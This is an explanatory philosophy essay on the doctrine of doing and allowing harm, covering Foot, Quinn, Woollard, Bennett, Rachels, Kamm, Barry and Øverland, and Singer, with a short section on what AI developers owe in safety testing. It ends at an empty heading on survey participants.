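# The duty to prevent harm, its weight for institutions, and who should pay to prevent harm from AI

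## What is the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it?

The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. Most people hold some version of this view. They think, for example, that sending a starving stranger poisoned food is worse than sending nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine is true and about where to draw the line between causing harm and failing to prevent it. The answers affect how much private people, companies and governments must each give up to keep others safe.

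The British philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the doctrine in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984) with two rescue stories. In both, a driver is hurrying in a jeep to save five people from drowning in the rising tide. In the first, the driver hears on the way that someone elsewhere needs rescuing from a different disaster, but there is no time for both, so the driver goes on to the five. In the second, a man is stuck on a narrow, rocky road, and the driver can reach the five only by running over him. He is in no danger except from the jeep. In both stories the choice is between one death and five. Yet Foot thought, and expected most readers to agree, that the driver may leave the distant stranger to die but may not run over the man on the road.

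Foot traced the difference to two kinds of right. People have rights against interference, which give everyone else a negative duty, or a duty not to harm them. Sometimes people also have a right to goods or services, and whoever owes them these has a positive duty. The duty to prevent harm that one would not be causing oneself is a positive duty. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the article that began the modern debate, extends the term "positive duty" to charity, although nobody can strictly claim charity as owed.

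Neither duty is absolute. Someone may destroy a house to keep a fire from spreading, or break a promise to deal with an emergency. Foot held only that it typically takes more to justify interfering with a person than to justify withholding help. This difference remains even when the duty to help is very strict. Parents must feed their children, for example, but they may not commit murder to get the food. It is hard to judge whether a good argument supports this ranking until it is clear which conduct falls under which duty.

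### Four relations to a harmful sequence

Foot starts from the idea that a harm is the end of a sequence of events. A person can start that sequence, sustain it, enable it or not stop it.

Water can damage a downstairs neighbour's ceiling in all four ways. A tenant who turns on the bath tap and goes out starts the sequence. If the tap is on a timer and about to shut off, a visitor who presses the button again although the bath is full sustains the sequence. Someone who takes away a bucket that is catching drips from a pipe enables the damage by removing what held it back. A flatmate who sees the bath overflowing and could turn off the tap, but walks past, is doing what Foot called "forbearing to prevent". She classed starting and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it.

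Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, argues that an agent allows harm when the harmful sequence is independent of the agent in the right way, even if it was not under way before the agent arrived. The argument uses a counterexample from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has let the neighbour die, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before he left. Woollard concedes that Foot never explained what the right kind of independence is, and offers a rough proposal that the agent must be connected to the harm only through something negative, such as fuel that he did not bring.

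An agent can cause a harm that would have happened without them, so asking whether it would have happened anyway does not settle the matter either. In a case that Woollard takes from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots a victim while a colleague across the street stands ready to fire at the first sign of hesitation. The victim would have died even if the assassin had not fired, but the assassin still killed him rather than merely allowing him to die.

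Philosophers agree least about enabling harm. Woollard describes a pair of cases due to Jeff McMahan, in which a person has jumped from a burning building towards a firefighter's safety net. If an enemy pulls the net away, the enemy seems to kill the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net because two other people are about to jump elsewhere, the firefighter seems only to let the jumper die. To rule out the difference in motives as the explanation, Woollard gives both actions to a private citizen who needs a net to save his wife, and finds that he does harm if he takes the jumper's net but only allows it if he takes back his own. On Woollard's account, then, whether removing a barrier counts as doing or allowing harm depends partly on who owns the barrier.

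Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), treat enabling as a category of its own. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, goes through their main cases, which all involve a cart that rolls down a hill and injures a man named Bill. If Sue pushes the cart, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she does not put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, she enables harm. In this last case, something Sue did connects her to the injury, but no unbroken physical process runs from her through the cart to Bill. Barry and Øverland report that people disagree about such cases, and that their verdicts shift with what Sue knew and how much she would have had to sacrifice to leave the rock alone; verdicts on the push do not shift in this way.

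*Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019) places supplying the means of harm in the same category. A rich country that knowingly sells arms to a dictatorship, which then terrorises its population, contributes to the harm by enabling it. In this wider sense, enabling harm means removing a barrier to it or providing the means for it without directly causing it.

### Acting, intending and ease of avoidance

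A person can do harm by failing to act, and can allow harm by acting. Foot pointed out that when an actor misses a show, the actor has usually ruined it, not merely let it be ruined. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, suggests that the actor's omission starts a very short sequence of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example of allowing harm by acting, in which a donor rings a lawyer to cancel a regular payment and a child starves as a result. The donor has acted, but the effect is the same as never having offered the money.

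Bennett, who devised the example of the cancelled payment, did not class it as allowing harm. In *Morality and Consequences* (1981), he imagined that his accountant was about to sign away a tenth of his income for a village well because of a misunderstanding, and that he phoned to stop the payment. Bennett sorted conduct by bodily movement. Only a few of the ways he could have moved at that moment would have stopped the payment, so he counted himself as positively instrumental in the village's loss. He added that nobody would see the faintest moral difference between making the call and not sending money in the first place, and he took this as evidence that the line between doing and allowing has no moral weight. A defender of the doctrine can reply that he drew the line in the wrong place, since in both cases he kept his money. Bennett anticipated this reply and asked for a way of drawing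 the line that did not already rest on a moral judgement. This demand is fair, and accounts that appeal to who owns what, such as Woollard's, have to address it.

Whether someone causes or allows harm is a separate question from whether they intend it. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune allows the death and intends it. The driver of a runaway tram who steers away from five workers and towards one kills that worker without intending to. To test which distinction matters morally, Foot compared two hospitals. In one, doctors give a fifth of a scarce drug to each of five patients, although a sixth patient will die without the whole dose. In the other, doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient whom they cannot move. Foot thought that the doctors may share out the drug but may not make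 the gas. Intention can't explain the difference, because nobody in either hospital wants the one patient to die and the death is of no use to anyone. She still gave intention some role. Letting a beggar starve because researchers need a body seemed to her closer to injuring him than to refusing him aid.

Refraining from harm is usually easier than preventing it. Bennett explained that this is because an order to do something confines a person to a small part of the conduct open to them, while an order not to do something usually leaves nearly all of it free. He compared the two orders to being banished to Liechtenstein and being banished from it. But throwing a life preserver takes only a second, and refraining from harm can take great effort. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a motorist whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree with all their strength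 to keep a light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian.

Lichtenberg argues in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that such exceptions have become part of ordinary life. Driving, heating a house or buying a phone may each contribute a little to harming distant people, through climate change or wars over minerals. Someone who tried to stop contributing would have to change almost everything about how they live. If Lichtenberg is right, the duty not to harm can be as intrusive as any duty to help.

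### How strong a duty is

Calling one duty stricter than another is vague without a way to measure strictness. Barry and Øverland call a duty stringent to the extent that it constrains people and can demand much of them. A duty constrains people if they cannot excuse a breach by how burdensome compliance would have been, or by some other good that the breach made possible. Nobody may break an innocent person's arm merely because refraining would be burdensome, whereas a large enough burden does excuse rudeness. A duty's demandingness shows in what people must do after they breach it. Someone who has broken an arm must ordinarily bear a large burden to treat or compensate the victim, while someone who has been rude can usually settle the matter with an apology.

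Some duties are owed to a particular person. A driver who injures a pedestrian owes that pedestrian more than they owe other people with similar injuries. Duties also differ in whether they are enforceable, meaning that others may compel someone to comply. Most people think people may use proportionate force to prevent an assault. Far fewer would allow force against a bystander who refuses to help, although Barry and Øverland argue that duties to assist are enforceable too.

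Their remaining terms express stringency as a quantity. The required cost is the most a person has a duty to give up for a given purpose, the necessary cost is what achieving that purpose would take, and the actual cost is what the person gives up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a passer-by has a duty to give up at most $100 to save a stranger's ceiling from a flood. If an emergency plumber charges $80, the necessary cost is below the required cost, and the passer-by has a duty to pay. If the plumber charges $400, the passer-by has no such duty. A passer-by who pays anyway bears an actual cost of $400, which is $300 more than the required cost. Now suppose that the required cost for the tenant who left the tap running is $2,000. The tenant must pay the $400. The plumber charges both people the same price, so their duties differ only because their required costs differ. How large that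 difference really is remains in dispute. Barry and Øverland add that a high required cost does not oblige anyone to waste money. If no plumber could arrive before the ceiling fell, the tenant would have no reason to hire one.

### Safety work on frontier AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), face a version of the tenant's and the passer-by's problem. They can test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release, and monitor how it behaves and how people use it, so that someone can notice harm and stop it. Both testing and monitoring cost money, and testing can also delay a release and its benefits.

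Suppose a developer could make a serious accident less likely by testing a model for another six months. If releasing the model without those tests would be a way of causing harm, the tests are part of the duty not to harm, and others can demand them even if the burden on the developer is heavy. If the tests would only protect strangers from harm that comes from somewhere else, they are a form of aid, and a smaller burden would excuse the developer from them. A developer whose model gives an attacker the means to do damage may fit neither description. It would then owe more than a bystander and less than the attacker, as Barry and Øverland hold for those who enable harm.

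## Is causing harm really worse than failing to prevent it?

In 1973 the American Medical Association endorsed a statement that let doctors stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient but condemned mercy killing. Rachels (1975) replied in a medical journal with *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, a classic attack on the doctrine of doing and allowing. He argued that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and defended this with the stories of two men who each want a child dead.

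Smith will receive a large inheritance if his six-year-old cousin dies. While the boy is taking a bath, Smith drowns him and makes it look like an accident. Jones would gain in the same way from his own cousin's death. He enters the bathroom planning to do what Smith did, but just then the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is ready to push the boy's head back under, but he doesn't need to, and the boy drowns while he watches.

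The argument has four steps:

1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his cousin die.
2. If killing were worse in itself than letting die, Smith would have behaved worse than Jones.
3. Smith did not behave worse. Both men acted for money and wanted the boy dead, and it would be no defence for Jones to say that he had only stood there.
4. So killing is not worse in itself than letting die.

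Rachels also tried to explain why people commonly think killing is worse than letting die. They hear about killing mostly from reports of murders, and about letting die mostly from cases in which doctors act out of kindness. He argued that the murderers' motives make killing look worse, and people wrongly conclude that killing is worse in itself.

Scott Hill, one of several critics whose replies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects, denies that the two cases are alike. Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, but Smith could not, because his cousin was in no danger until Smith came in. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and holds him under when he could simply watch. This man seems worse than either Smith or Jones, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But perhaps the third man seems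 worse only because he seems more malicious.

Frances Kamm doubts that people really see Smith and Jones as equals. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. Her test measures how strict a duty is by what a person must bear after failing to meet it, as in the case of the tenant who has to pay for the flood. Readers who would spare both men can replace death with a smaller loss, such as an arm.

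Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, killing and letting die may not be equally bad in general. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, pointed out that generalizing from one pair of cases assumes that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from its features. If killing always added the same amount of wrongness, a single pair of cases without a difference would prove that the amount was zero. But Kagan saw no reason why the features should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication.

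He added that the same method could prove the opposite. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) describes such a pair of cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would not reach the hospital. In the other case, the boulder is blocking Bob's road, and if he pushes it aside, it will roll down the slope and kill Victor. Most people think that Bob may refuse to block the boulder but may not push it. If one pair of cases could settle the matter, this pair would prove that killing is worse than letting die, which contradicts what Rachels's pair would prove.

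An example with invented figures shows how the common verdicts on both pairs could be right. Suppose a death counts 100 points against an agent's conduct, and whatever the agent would lose by behaving differently counts in the agent's favour, at full weight if the agent allows the death but at a tenth of its weight if the agent causes it. Bob would lose his life, which is also worth 100 points. That cancels all 100 points against letting the boulder roll, but only 10 of the 100 against pushing it. Smith and Jones would lose only the chance to profit from a child's death, which counts for nothing at either weight, so their conduct is equally bad.

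In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) reached a similar result by separating justification from blame. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission. Yet when neither has any justification, a break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm, and much less on how easily other considerations can override the right in question. Similarly, killing can be harder to justify than letting die, although an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally bad. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them is a poor test of the doctrine.

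This reply defends the doctrine against Rachels but gives no reason to believe the doctrine. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson accepted that duties not to harm outweigh duties to help, but wrote in 2008 that she knew of "no thoroughly convincing account" of where the difference comes from. Fischer quotes this remark in *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry* as a challenge that defenders of the doctrine have to meet.

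### Whose body is it?

Quinn argued that killing is harder to justify than letting die because a person's body belongs to that person. He returned to the man stuck on the narrow road, whom Foot's driver could run over to save five others from drowning. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, whether the driver could kill the man would depend only on whether others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. The man's refusal would make no difference. His body, in Quinn's words, "seems rather to belong to the human community". For it to be his, his say over it must be able to override the greater needs of others.

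People's say over their own bodies includes the power to consent to harm. If harming people were just as wrong when they agreed to it, the rule against harm would protect people's bodies without giving them any authority over their bodies.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had shown only that people need some protected rights, not why these should be rights against being harmed rather than rights to be helped. A morality could instead give rights over the upper half of the body priority over rights over the lower half, or rank the rights of children and adults. Such schemes look arbitrary, but each would sometimes let one person's say prevail over the greater needs of others. Quinn therefore needed to explain why rights against harm in particular should be protected.

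Woollard accepts this criticism and tries to fill the gap with the idea of imposition, an intrusion by one person into what belongs to another. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the driver's conduct intrudes on the pedestrian's body, which Woollard calls causal imposition. Now suppose the pedestrian is in danger from something else, and the driver could save them only by swerving into a tree. If the driver had a duty to swerve, the pedestrian's need would intrude on the driver, who would have to use their own body and car for the pedestrian's benefit. Woollard calls this normative imposition.

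On her account, something belongs to a person only if that person has some protection both against others interfering with it and against having to use it for others. She draws on the legal theorist A. M. Honoré, who held that an owner's rights include keeping others from interfering with a thing and using it oneself. Protection against interference yields a constraint on doing harm, so Bob may not push the boulder onto Victor. The right to use one's own things yields a permission to allow harm, so Bob may drive to the hospital. A person's body would not fully belong to them if morality contained only one of these. With only the constraint, nobody would be allowed to run Bob over, but he would have to put his body and his car wherever they did the most good. With only the permission, Bob could keep his car for himself, but nothing would forbid him to push the boulder onto Victor.

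A critic could propose a different kind of belonging, under which others must neither damage a person's body nor let it come to harm. Woollard replies that this would extend each person's authority to other people's bodies, because others would have to use their bodies to keep that person safe. If a sudden rainstorm soaks someone, a bystander who doesn't offer a spare umbrella has not infringed that person's authority over their body. Authority over what belongs to someone lets them keep other people out, but gives them no control over the weather or other people's umbrellas. This also answers Howard-Snyder. Woollard's line between doing and allowing harm follows the boundary between what belongs to one person and what belongs to another, while a line between the upper and lower halves of the body does not.

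Neither protection is absolute. If someone has a heart attack in front of a car's owner, the owner may have to drive them to hospital even if this damages the car. But Woollard argues that the protections must still count when lives are at stake, because authority that disappeared whenever something important came up would be merely token.

Woollard acknowledges that her conclusion is conditional. If anything belongs to people in this sense, then some version of the doctrine is true. An opponent can reply that people's bodies are theirs only because the world goes better when others mostly let them control their bodies. Woollard finds it highly implausible that a person's body does not genuinely belong to them, but leaves it to a wider moral theory to explain why it does. Her argument requires that doing harm be significantly harder to justify than failing to prevent it, but does not specify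 how much harder.

A well-known case of Thomson's also challenges the constraint. In it, a bystander can turn a runaway tram away from five people and onto one. Most people think the bystander may turn it, although this kills the one. Derek Parfit concluded that the direction in which a threat is already heading gives nobody a reason not to redirect it. Kamm answers with a tram that has five people on each track. If killing and letting die were equally bad, the bystander would be free to turn it, yet clearly the bystander must leave it alone. So if turning the tram to save five is permissible, it is permissible despite the difference between killing and letting die. Thomson herself later decided that the bystander may not turn it at all. She argued that nobody has a duty to turn a tram onto themselves to save five strangers, so the bystander may not force someone else to die to save them.

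### Counting the ways to move

Bennett's method of sorting conduct by bodily movement led him to reject the doctrine that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. *Negation and Abstention* applies the method to a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one case, an agent pushes the vehicle over the edge. In the other, it is already rolling and the agent does not stop it with a rock. The agent made the vehicle's destruction happen if only a tiny share of the ways the agent could have moved, including staying still, would have led to it, and allowed it if nearly all would have.

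Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent could have made any of 1,000 equally specific movements. If the vehicle is stationary, 10 of them would push it hard enough to start it rolling, so an agent who makes one of these destroys it. If it is already rolling, 10 would move the rock into its path, so an agent who makes one of the other 990 lets it roll to its destruction. Bennett compared how specific the descriptions of the movements are, because there are infinitely many movements on each side and he could not count them.

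In his earlier lectures, Bennett called this distinction "obviously without moral significance". He argued that if someone's conduct leads to disaster, the fact that most alternatives would also have done so cannot lessen the blame. He then extended this conclusion to killing and letting die. He argued that letting someone die involves being negatively relevant to a death, plus further features, such as knowing of the danger, that tend to make conduct worse.

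Critics have mostly attacked Bennett's account with cases about keeping still. In one of Quinn's versions, Henry is in a room full of fine dust. If he stays completely still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement will prevent this. Only one of Henry's options leads to Bill's death, so on Bennett's account Henry kills Bill by sitting still. Quinn then replaced the dust with a motion detector, so that any movement sets off the explosion. Nearly all of Henry's options now lead to Bill's death, so on Bennett's account Henry merely allows the death if he waves an arm. Both results seem backwards. Moral judgements about these cases also count against Bennett's account. If five other lives depended on it, staying still in the dust would seem permissible, but moving in front of the detector would not.

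Bennett's account has similar trouble with the assassin whose colleague is ready to fire. Almost anything the assassin could have done would have ended in the victim's death, so the account seems to imply that he only allowed it.

Bennett did not change his view of Henry's case. He suspected that people mistake stillness for a sign of allowing because keeping still normally has the same result as most other ways of behaving. He asked readers to imagine Henry sweating and straining to keep still because he wants the explosion. Keeping still then feels much more like making it happen. He also described someone who suffocates another person by sitting on their chest and not moving. These cases show that a person can kill by keeping still, but they do less to explain how Henry could merely allow a death that he brings about by waving his arm in front of a motion detector.

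Bennett was less sure of his way of measuring the options. He conceded that if people measured them by something other than bodily movement, the claim that the distinction has no moral weight might be less compelling. Woollard argues that the distinction matters even on Bennett's own measure. A duty to do one specific thing with one's body leaves little room for anything else, just as being banished to Liechtenstein leaves a person far fewer places to go than being banished from it. We can learn a good deal from counting options about how far a duty takes away a person's control over their own body, though perhaps little about how much to blame someone after a disaster. Woollard's defence of the doctrine rests on that control.

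### What responsible agents must accept

Samuel Scheffler defends the doctrine without settling where the line between doing and allowing harm falls. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, he argues that people who hold themselves to a moral requirement treat it as their job to regulate their conduct according to reasons. Regulating their conduct is itself something they do, and they can't do it just by letting things happen. Anyone who accepts moral requirements therefore already gives special importance to their own doings.

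Scheffler then argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this importance. If morality required only that people make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world, they would have to see their own agency, and everyone else's, as a tool for producing good outcomes. But people who hold each other responsible do not think this way. Whether someone deserves blame does not depend on whether blaming them would do any good. Scheffler concludes that people could not stably hold one another to such a morality.

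Fischer agrees that moral rules guide what people do, but doubts the rest of Scheffler's argument. A rule could still require people to treat the harms they allow as seriously as the harms they cause, and it is hard to see anything incoherent in such a rule. Scheffler's argument would also mean that everyone who rejects the doctrine is confused about what a moral requirement is, which Fischer thinks claims too much.

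Fischer's own argument, which is about human psychology, is that people can build stable moral communities only if they care about morality. Fischer claims that they can care about it only if it treats causing harm as harder to justify than allowing it. Caring takes attention, emotion and self-control, which people also need for their work and plans. In one of Fischer's examples, a researcher discovers, the day before production starts, that her new medicine causes severe long-term harm. Others expect her to picture the victims, lose sleep and stop the factory. If people had to respond this way to every harm they could prevent, they would have little energy left for their work and plans.

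This may show only that people need to believe the doctrine. Fischer thinks this objection has an answer, but a community could depend on a belief that is useful but false.

### Can anyone trust these judgements?

Nearly all of these arguments rely on judgements about cases, and some critics think these judgements depend too much on wording. They cite an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two plans for dealing with a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read about the plans in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

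| Wording | Certain plan | Gamble | Chose certain plan | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Die | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% | 78% |

The wording did not change the outcomes. If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, and the gamble saves 200 people on average. Kahneman and Tversky explained the reversal by arguing that people mind a loss more than they mind missing a gain of the same size. The word "saved" leads people to take 600 deaths as the starting point and see each survivor as a gain, while the word "die" leads them to see each death as a loss.

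Critics such as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Tamara Horowitz apply this explanation to the doctrine. Being killed seems like losing one's life, while not being rescued seems like only missing a chance to keep it. The belief that killing is worse might then reflect only a stronger aversion to losses. If rewording can reverse people's preference between identical outcomes, it may also reverse their judgements about killing and letting die.

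Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, because poisonous snakes will overrun the town within hours and kill everyone unprotected. The driver can get there in time only by running over a healthy person blocking the road. All six stand to lose lives they now have, yet it still seems wrong to run over the one. Kamm adds that wording does not move the line between doing and allowing, because the starting point is what would happen without the agent's intervention, except where some other cause would have produced the same harm. Colombo objects that this presupposes a particular account of the distinction, but thinks that judgements about ordinary cases may be reliable even if wording affects borderline ones.

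Kamm's case is a good answer to the claim that aversion to losses explains the whole doctrine. A simpler reason for caution about the experiment is that Kahneman and Tversky never asked anyone to choose between killing and letting die. A bigger problem for the doctrine's defenders may be the findings of Cushman and colleagues, who report that people's moral verdict on a behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. If people call something "doing" partly because they already think it wrong, it is no surprise that doing harm seems worse. Cushman and colleagues saw no special threat to the distinction, since moral judgement also affects how people apply the concepts of cause and intention.

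### Personal grounds and the victim's claim

Critics have told Woollard that she has two separate arguments, one for the agent's freedom to allow harm and one for the victim's protection against it. She answers that both protect people from intrusion, but her own example of a rare tree shows that one can apply without the other. Nobody has to make a great personal sacrifice to save such a tree, yet most people think it wrong to destroy the tree merely to avoid that sacrifice. The agent's freedom explains the difference, because it covers refusing to help but not doing damage. But it is permissible to destroy one rare tree to save several others, because a tree has no authority over itself, whereas it is wrong to kill one person to save several, because a person does have that authority.

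*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay from the blog *Hands and Cities*, objects to defending the doctrine that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it by appealing to the victim's interests. Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. Under the doctrine, she may drive past Wilfred if he is lying injured by the road, but she may not run him over if he is stuck on a narrow bridge. The essay argues that Wilfred loses the same thing in both cases and has no reason to care which way he dies, so it is hard to see why Maria must give up her life to avoid killing him. Replying that Wilfred has a stronger right not to be killed only restates the doctrine. Quinn's argument suggests a better answer, which is that Wilfred has reason to want a say over what others do to his body, whatever else may threaten him. The essay leaves room for practical justifications of the doctrine,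 such as its effects on trust, and having a say over one's own body may be another.

Kamm appeals to considerations about both the victim and the agent. Someone whom an agent lets die loses only what they would have had through the agent's help, and preventing the death would mean interfering with the agent. She also points out that a self-driving car can violate a victim's moral status just as a human driver can, but an argument that depends on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences.

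The personal grounds start from the agent, and it is a further question whether they apply to a state or a company, which has no body or life of its own:

- People's bodies and belongings are theirs to use, so another person's need does not automatically give them a duty to help (Woollard).
- People need room for their own lives, which a morality without the asymmetry would take up (Fischer).
- People have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, because regulating it is their job (Scheffler).

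Other grounds concern the victim's claim:

- People have authority over what others do to their bodies, even when others would gain more than they would lose (Quinn and Woollard).
- People have a stronger claim to what they already have without an agent's help than to what that help would give them (Kamm).

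## How much must a person give up to avoid causing harm, or to prevent it?

Even if causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it, the difference would be small if people had to make large sacrifices to help strangers, as some philosophers think they do.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence and Morality* (1972) that people who can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance" ought to do so. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it means muddy clothes. Children dying of poverty in distant countries are as vulnerable as the child in the pond, and money can help them. Singer therefore thought it wrong for people to spend their surplus on concerts, fashionable shoes or holidays.

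Most critics look for a difference between the nearby child and the distant ones. Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, doubt that this will work, so they deny that a passer-by must make a large sacrifice even for the child in the pond. The story shows only that the passer-by must accept muddy clothes, a duty that follows from almost any principle about helping others. Under Singer's principle, the passer-by would have to give up nearly everything short of their own life.

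Singer later offered a milder principle, that people must prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything "nearly as important". Barry and Øverland test it by imagining someone who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's hand. This person should save the life, even if several other people would each lose a hand as well. A hand is therefore not nearly as important as a life, and even under the milder principle the passer-by would have to give up a hand to save the child. In practice Singer asks for much less. He recommends that people who earn between $105,000 and $148,000 a year give away 5% of their income.

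Barry and Øverland think that a passer-by ordinarily has to give up only a moderate amount, even when the child is dying in front of them and nobody else can help. Someone who had pushed the child in or promised to look after the child would have to give up much more.

A case by the philosopher Peter Unger seems to show that even strangers can owe more than this. Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a Bugatti sports car. A runaway railway trolley will kill a child unless Bob throws a switch that sends it into his car. Barry and his co-author agree that Bob must throw the switch, but they think this is because he exposed his savings to undue risk by keeping them in a car. They then consider two cases in which his savings are somewhere safer. In one, Bob could transfer the money online to pay for a helicopter and an operation for a neighbour's dying child. In the other, he could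 turn an avalanche away from a child and onto his new house. They think Bob is permitted to refuse in both cases, at least if he knows that nobody will compensate him.

Bashshar Haydar argues in *Barry and Øverland's defence of a moderate principle of assistance* (2019) that this does not answer Singer. In one of his cases, Ali is fleeing Aleppo with everything he owns in his car, and he can save a child only by sacrificing the car. Ali has taken no undue risk, since driving away is his best chance of survival. If he must still give up the car, undue risk can't explain Bob's duty. Barry replies in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* that Ali, unlike Bob, may refuse unless others will compensate him for nearly all of his loss. Readers who think Ali must give up the car even without that compensation will still think Singer's challenge is unanswered.

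Barry also concedes that he and Øverland never settled how to measure whether a sacrifice is moderate. But he rejects Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's suggestion that a person's duty should depend on how difficult they find the sacrifice. On that view, a selfish rich man who found muddy trousers excruciating would owe almost nothing, while a generous woman who could easily part with nearly all her wealth would owe almost everything.

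### A ladder of required costs

According to Barry and Øverland, people who merely allow a harm must make a moderate sacrifice to protect the victim, people who enable it must sacrifice more, and people who do it must sacrifice the most. This ranking holds only when other things are equal, so a malicious bystander may owe more than a driver who causes an accident through no fault of their own.

The ladder is based on an idea they call "giving rise to cost". A person gives rise to cost if someone else suffers a serious loss because of that person's location, movements or decisions, and would not have suffered it if the person had been absent. Someone who pushes a cart towards a victim and someone who removes the rock that would have stopped it both give rise to cost. The victim can complain to either of them that the loss would not have happened if they had stayed away, but cannot make this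 complaint to a passer-by who fails to help. On this view, doers owe more than enablers because doers have more control over whether they give rise to cost.

The figures in this example are invented. A runaway cart is about to break Bill's leg, and Sue can stop it only by pushing her own vehicle into its path, which will wreck the vehicle. In every version, Sue could not have known about Bill until the cart was already rolling towards him, so she is not to blame for the danger.

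| Sue's relation to the harm | Required cost | If she has a $500 bicycle | If she has a $5,000 motorbike | If she has a $30,000 car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She set the cart rolling | $50,000 | Must wreck it | Must wreck it | Must wreck it |
| She removed a rock that would have stopped the cart | $15,000 | Must wreck it | Must wreck it | May refuse |
| She was only passing | $1,000 | Must wreck it | May refuse | May refuse |

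Bill's injury is the same throughout. Whether Sue must wreck the motorbike, for example, depends only on how she is connected to the injury.

Giving rise to cost does not match the three categories exactly. Suppose ten people each dump waste in a river, and any five people's waste would have been enough to kill Sally, who lives downstream. None of the ten individually gives rise to cost, since Sally would have died even without that person's waste. Barry thinks that each of them still owes more than an uninvolved person, but less than someone whose waste was necessary for her death. Some people also give rise to cost while merely allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case that Kagan devised against a similar test, in which a new king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. Had the king not existed, the brother would have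 inherited the throne and had plenty to eat.

George Pavlakos raised a more general doubt in his 2017 review of Barry and Øverland's book. To work out how much cost someone gives rise to, we must already know how that person was involved in causing the harm, so cost can't explain why the kinds of involvement differ. These objections weaken the explanation more than the ranking, which people may accept because it fits their judgements about cases.

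### Taking a barrier away

The middle step, enabling, is the most disputed because many philosophers deny that it is a separate category. The dispute is mostly about cases in which someone removes a barrier to harm, such as a firefighter who moves a safety net from under a jumper, or a donor who cancels a payment that would have saved lives. In another case, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more people arrive who will die without it. The doctor disconnects the patient, who dies, and saves the five. This looks like letting the patient die, even though the doctor had to do something to cause the death.

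McMahan sorts these cases by asking three questions:

- Did the person who removes the barrier also provide it?
- Does the barrier work by itself, or does it need something more from that person?
- Was it already holding the harm back?

On his account, people who remove a barrier merely allow the harm if they provided the barrier and it either still needed their help or was not yet working. Otherwise they do harm. The doctor provided the respirator and had to keep supplying it. The donor's money had not yet reached anyone. The firefighter's net needed nothing more from the firefighter, but it had not yet caught the jumper. All three therefore allow harm. An enemy who pulls away the same net does harm, because the enemy did not provide it.

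McMahan's account has trouble with the case of a hanging. Suppose an innocent man stands on a trap door with a noose around his neck, and the hangman pulls the lever. If the hangman owns the trap door, he provided the barrier that keeps the man from falling, and it stays in place only through the continued use of his property. McMahan may then have to say that the hangman merely lets the man die.

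Other philosophers give the same answer for every barrier. Quinn and Bennett count each removal as doing harm, which makes the doctor a killer. Foot is usually read as counting each as allowing harm, and Samuel Rickless defends this view by arguing that the enemy's malice distorts people's judgement. He thinks a passer-by who moved the net to save five others would merely let the jumper die. The hangman is different, he argues, because nothing threatened the man until the lever moved, so the hangman starts a new harmful sequence. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that the triggers of many guns also work by removing a barrier, and Rickless would presumably say that people who fire them start a new harmful sequence too.

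Those who accept a third category disagree about its moral weight. Matthew Hanser thinks preventing a rescue is no worse than allowing harm, unless the resources the victim needs belong to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall also thinks much depends on who has a right to the resource. Barry and Øverland place the whole category between doing and allowing harm.

### What survey participants thought

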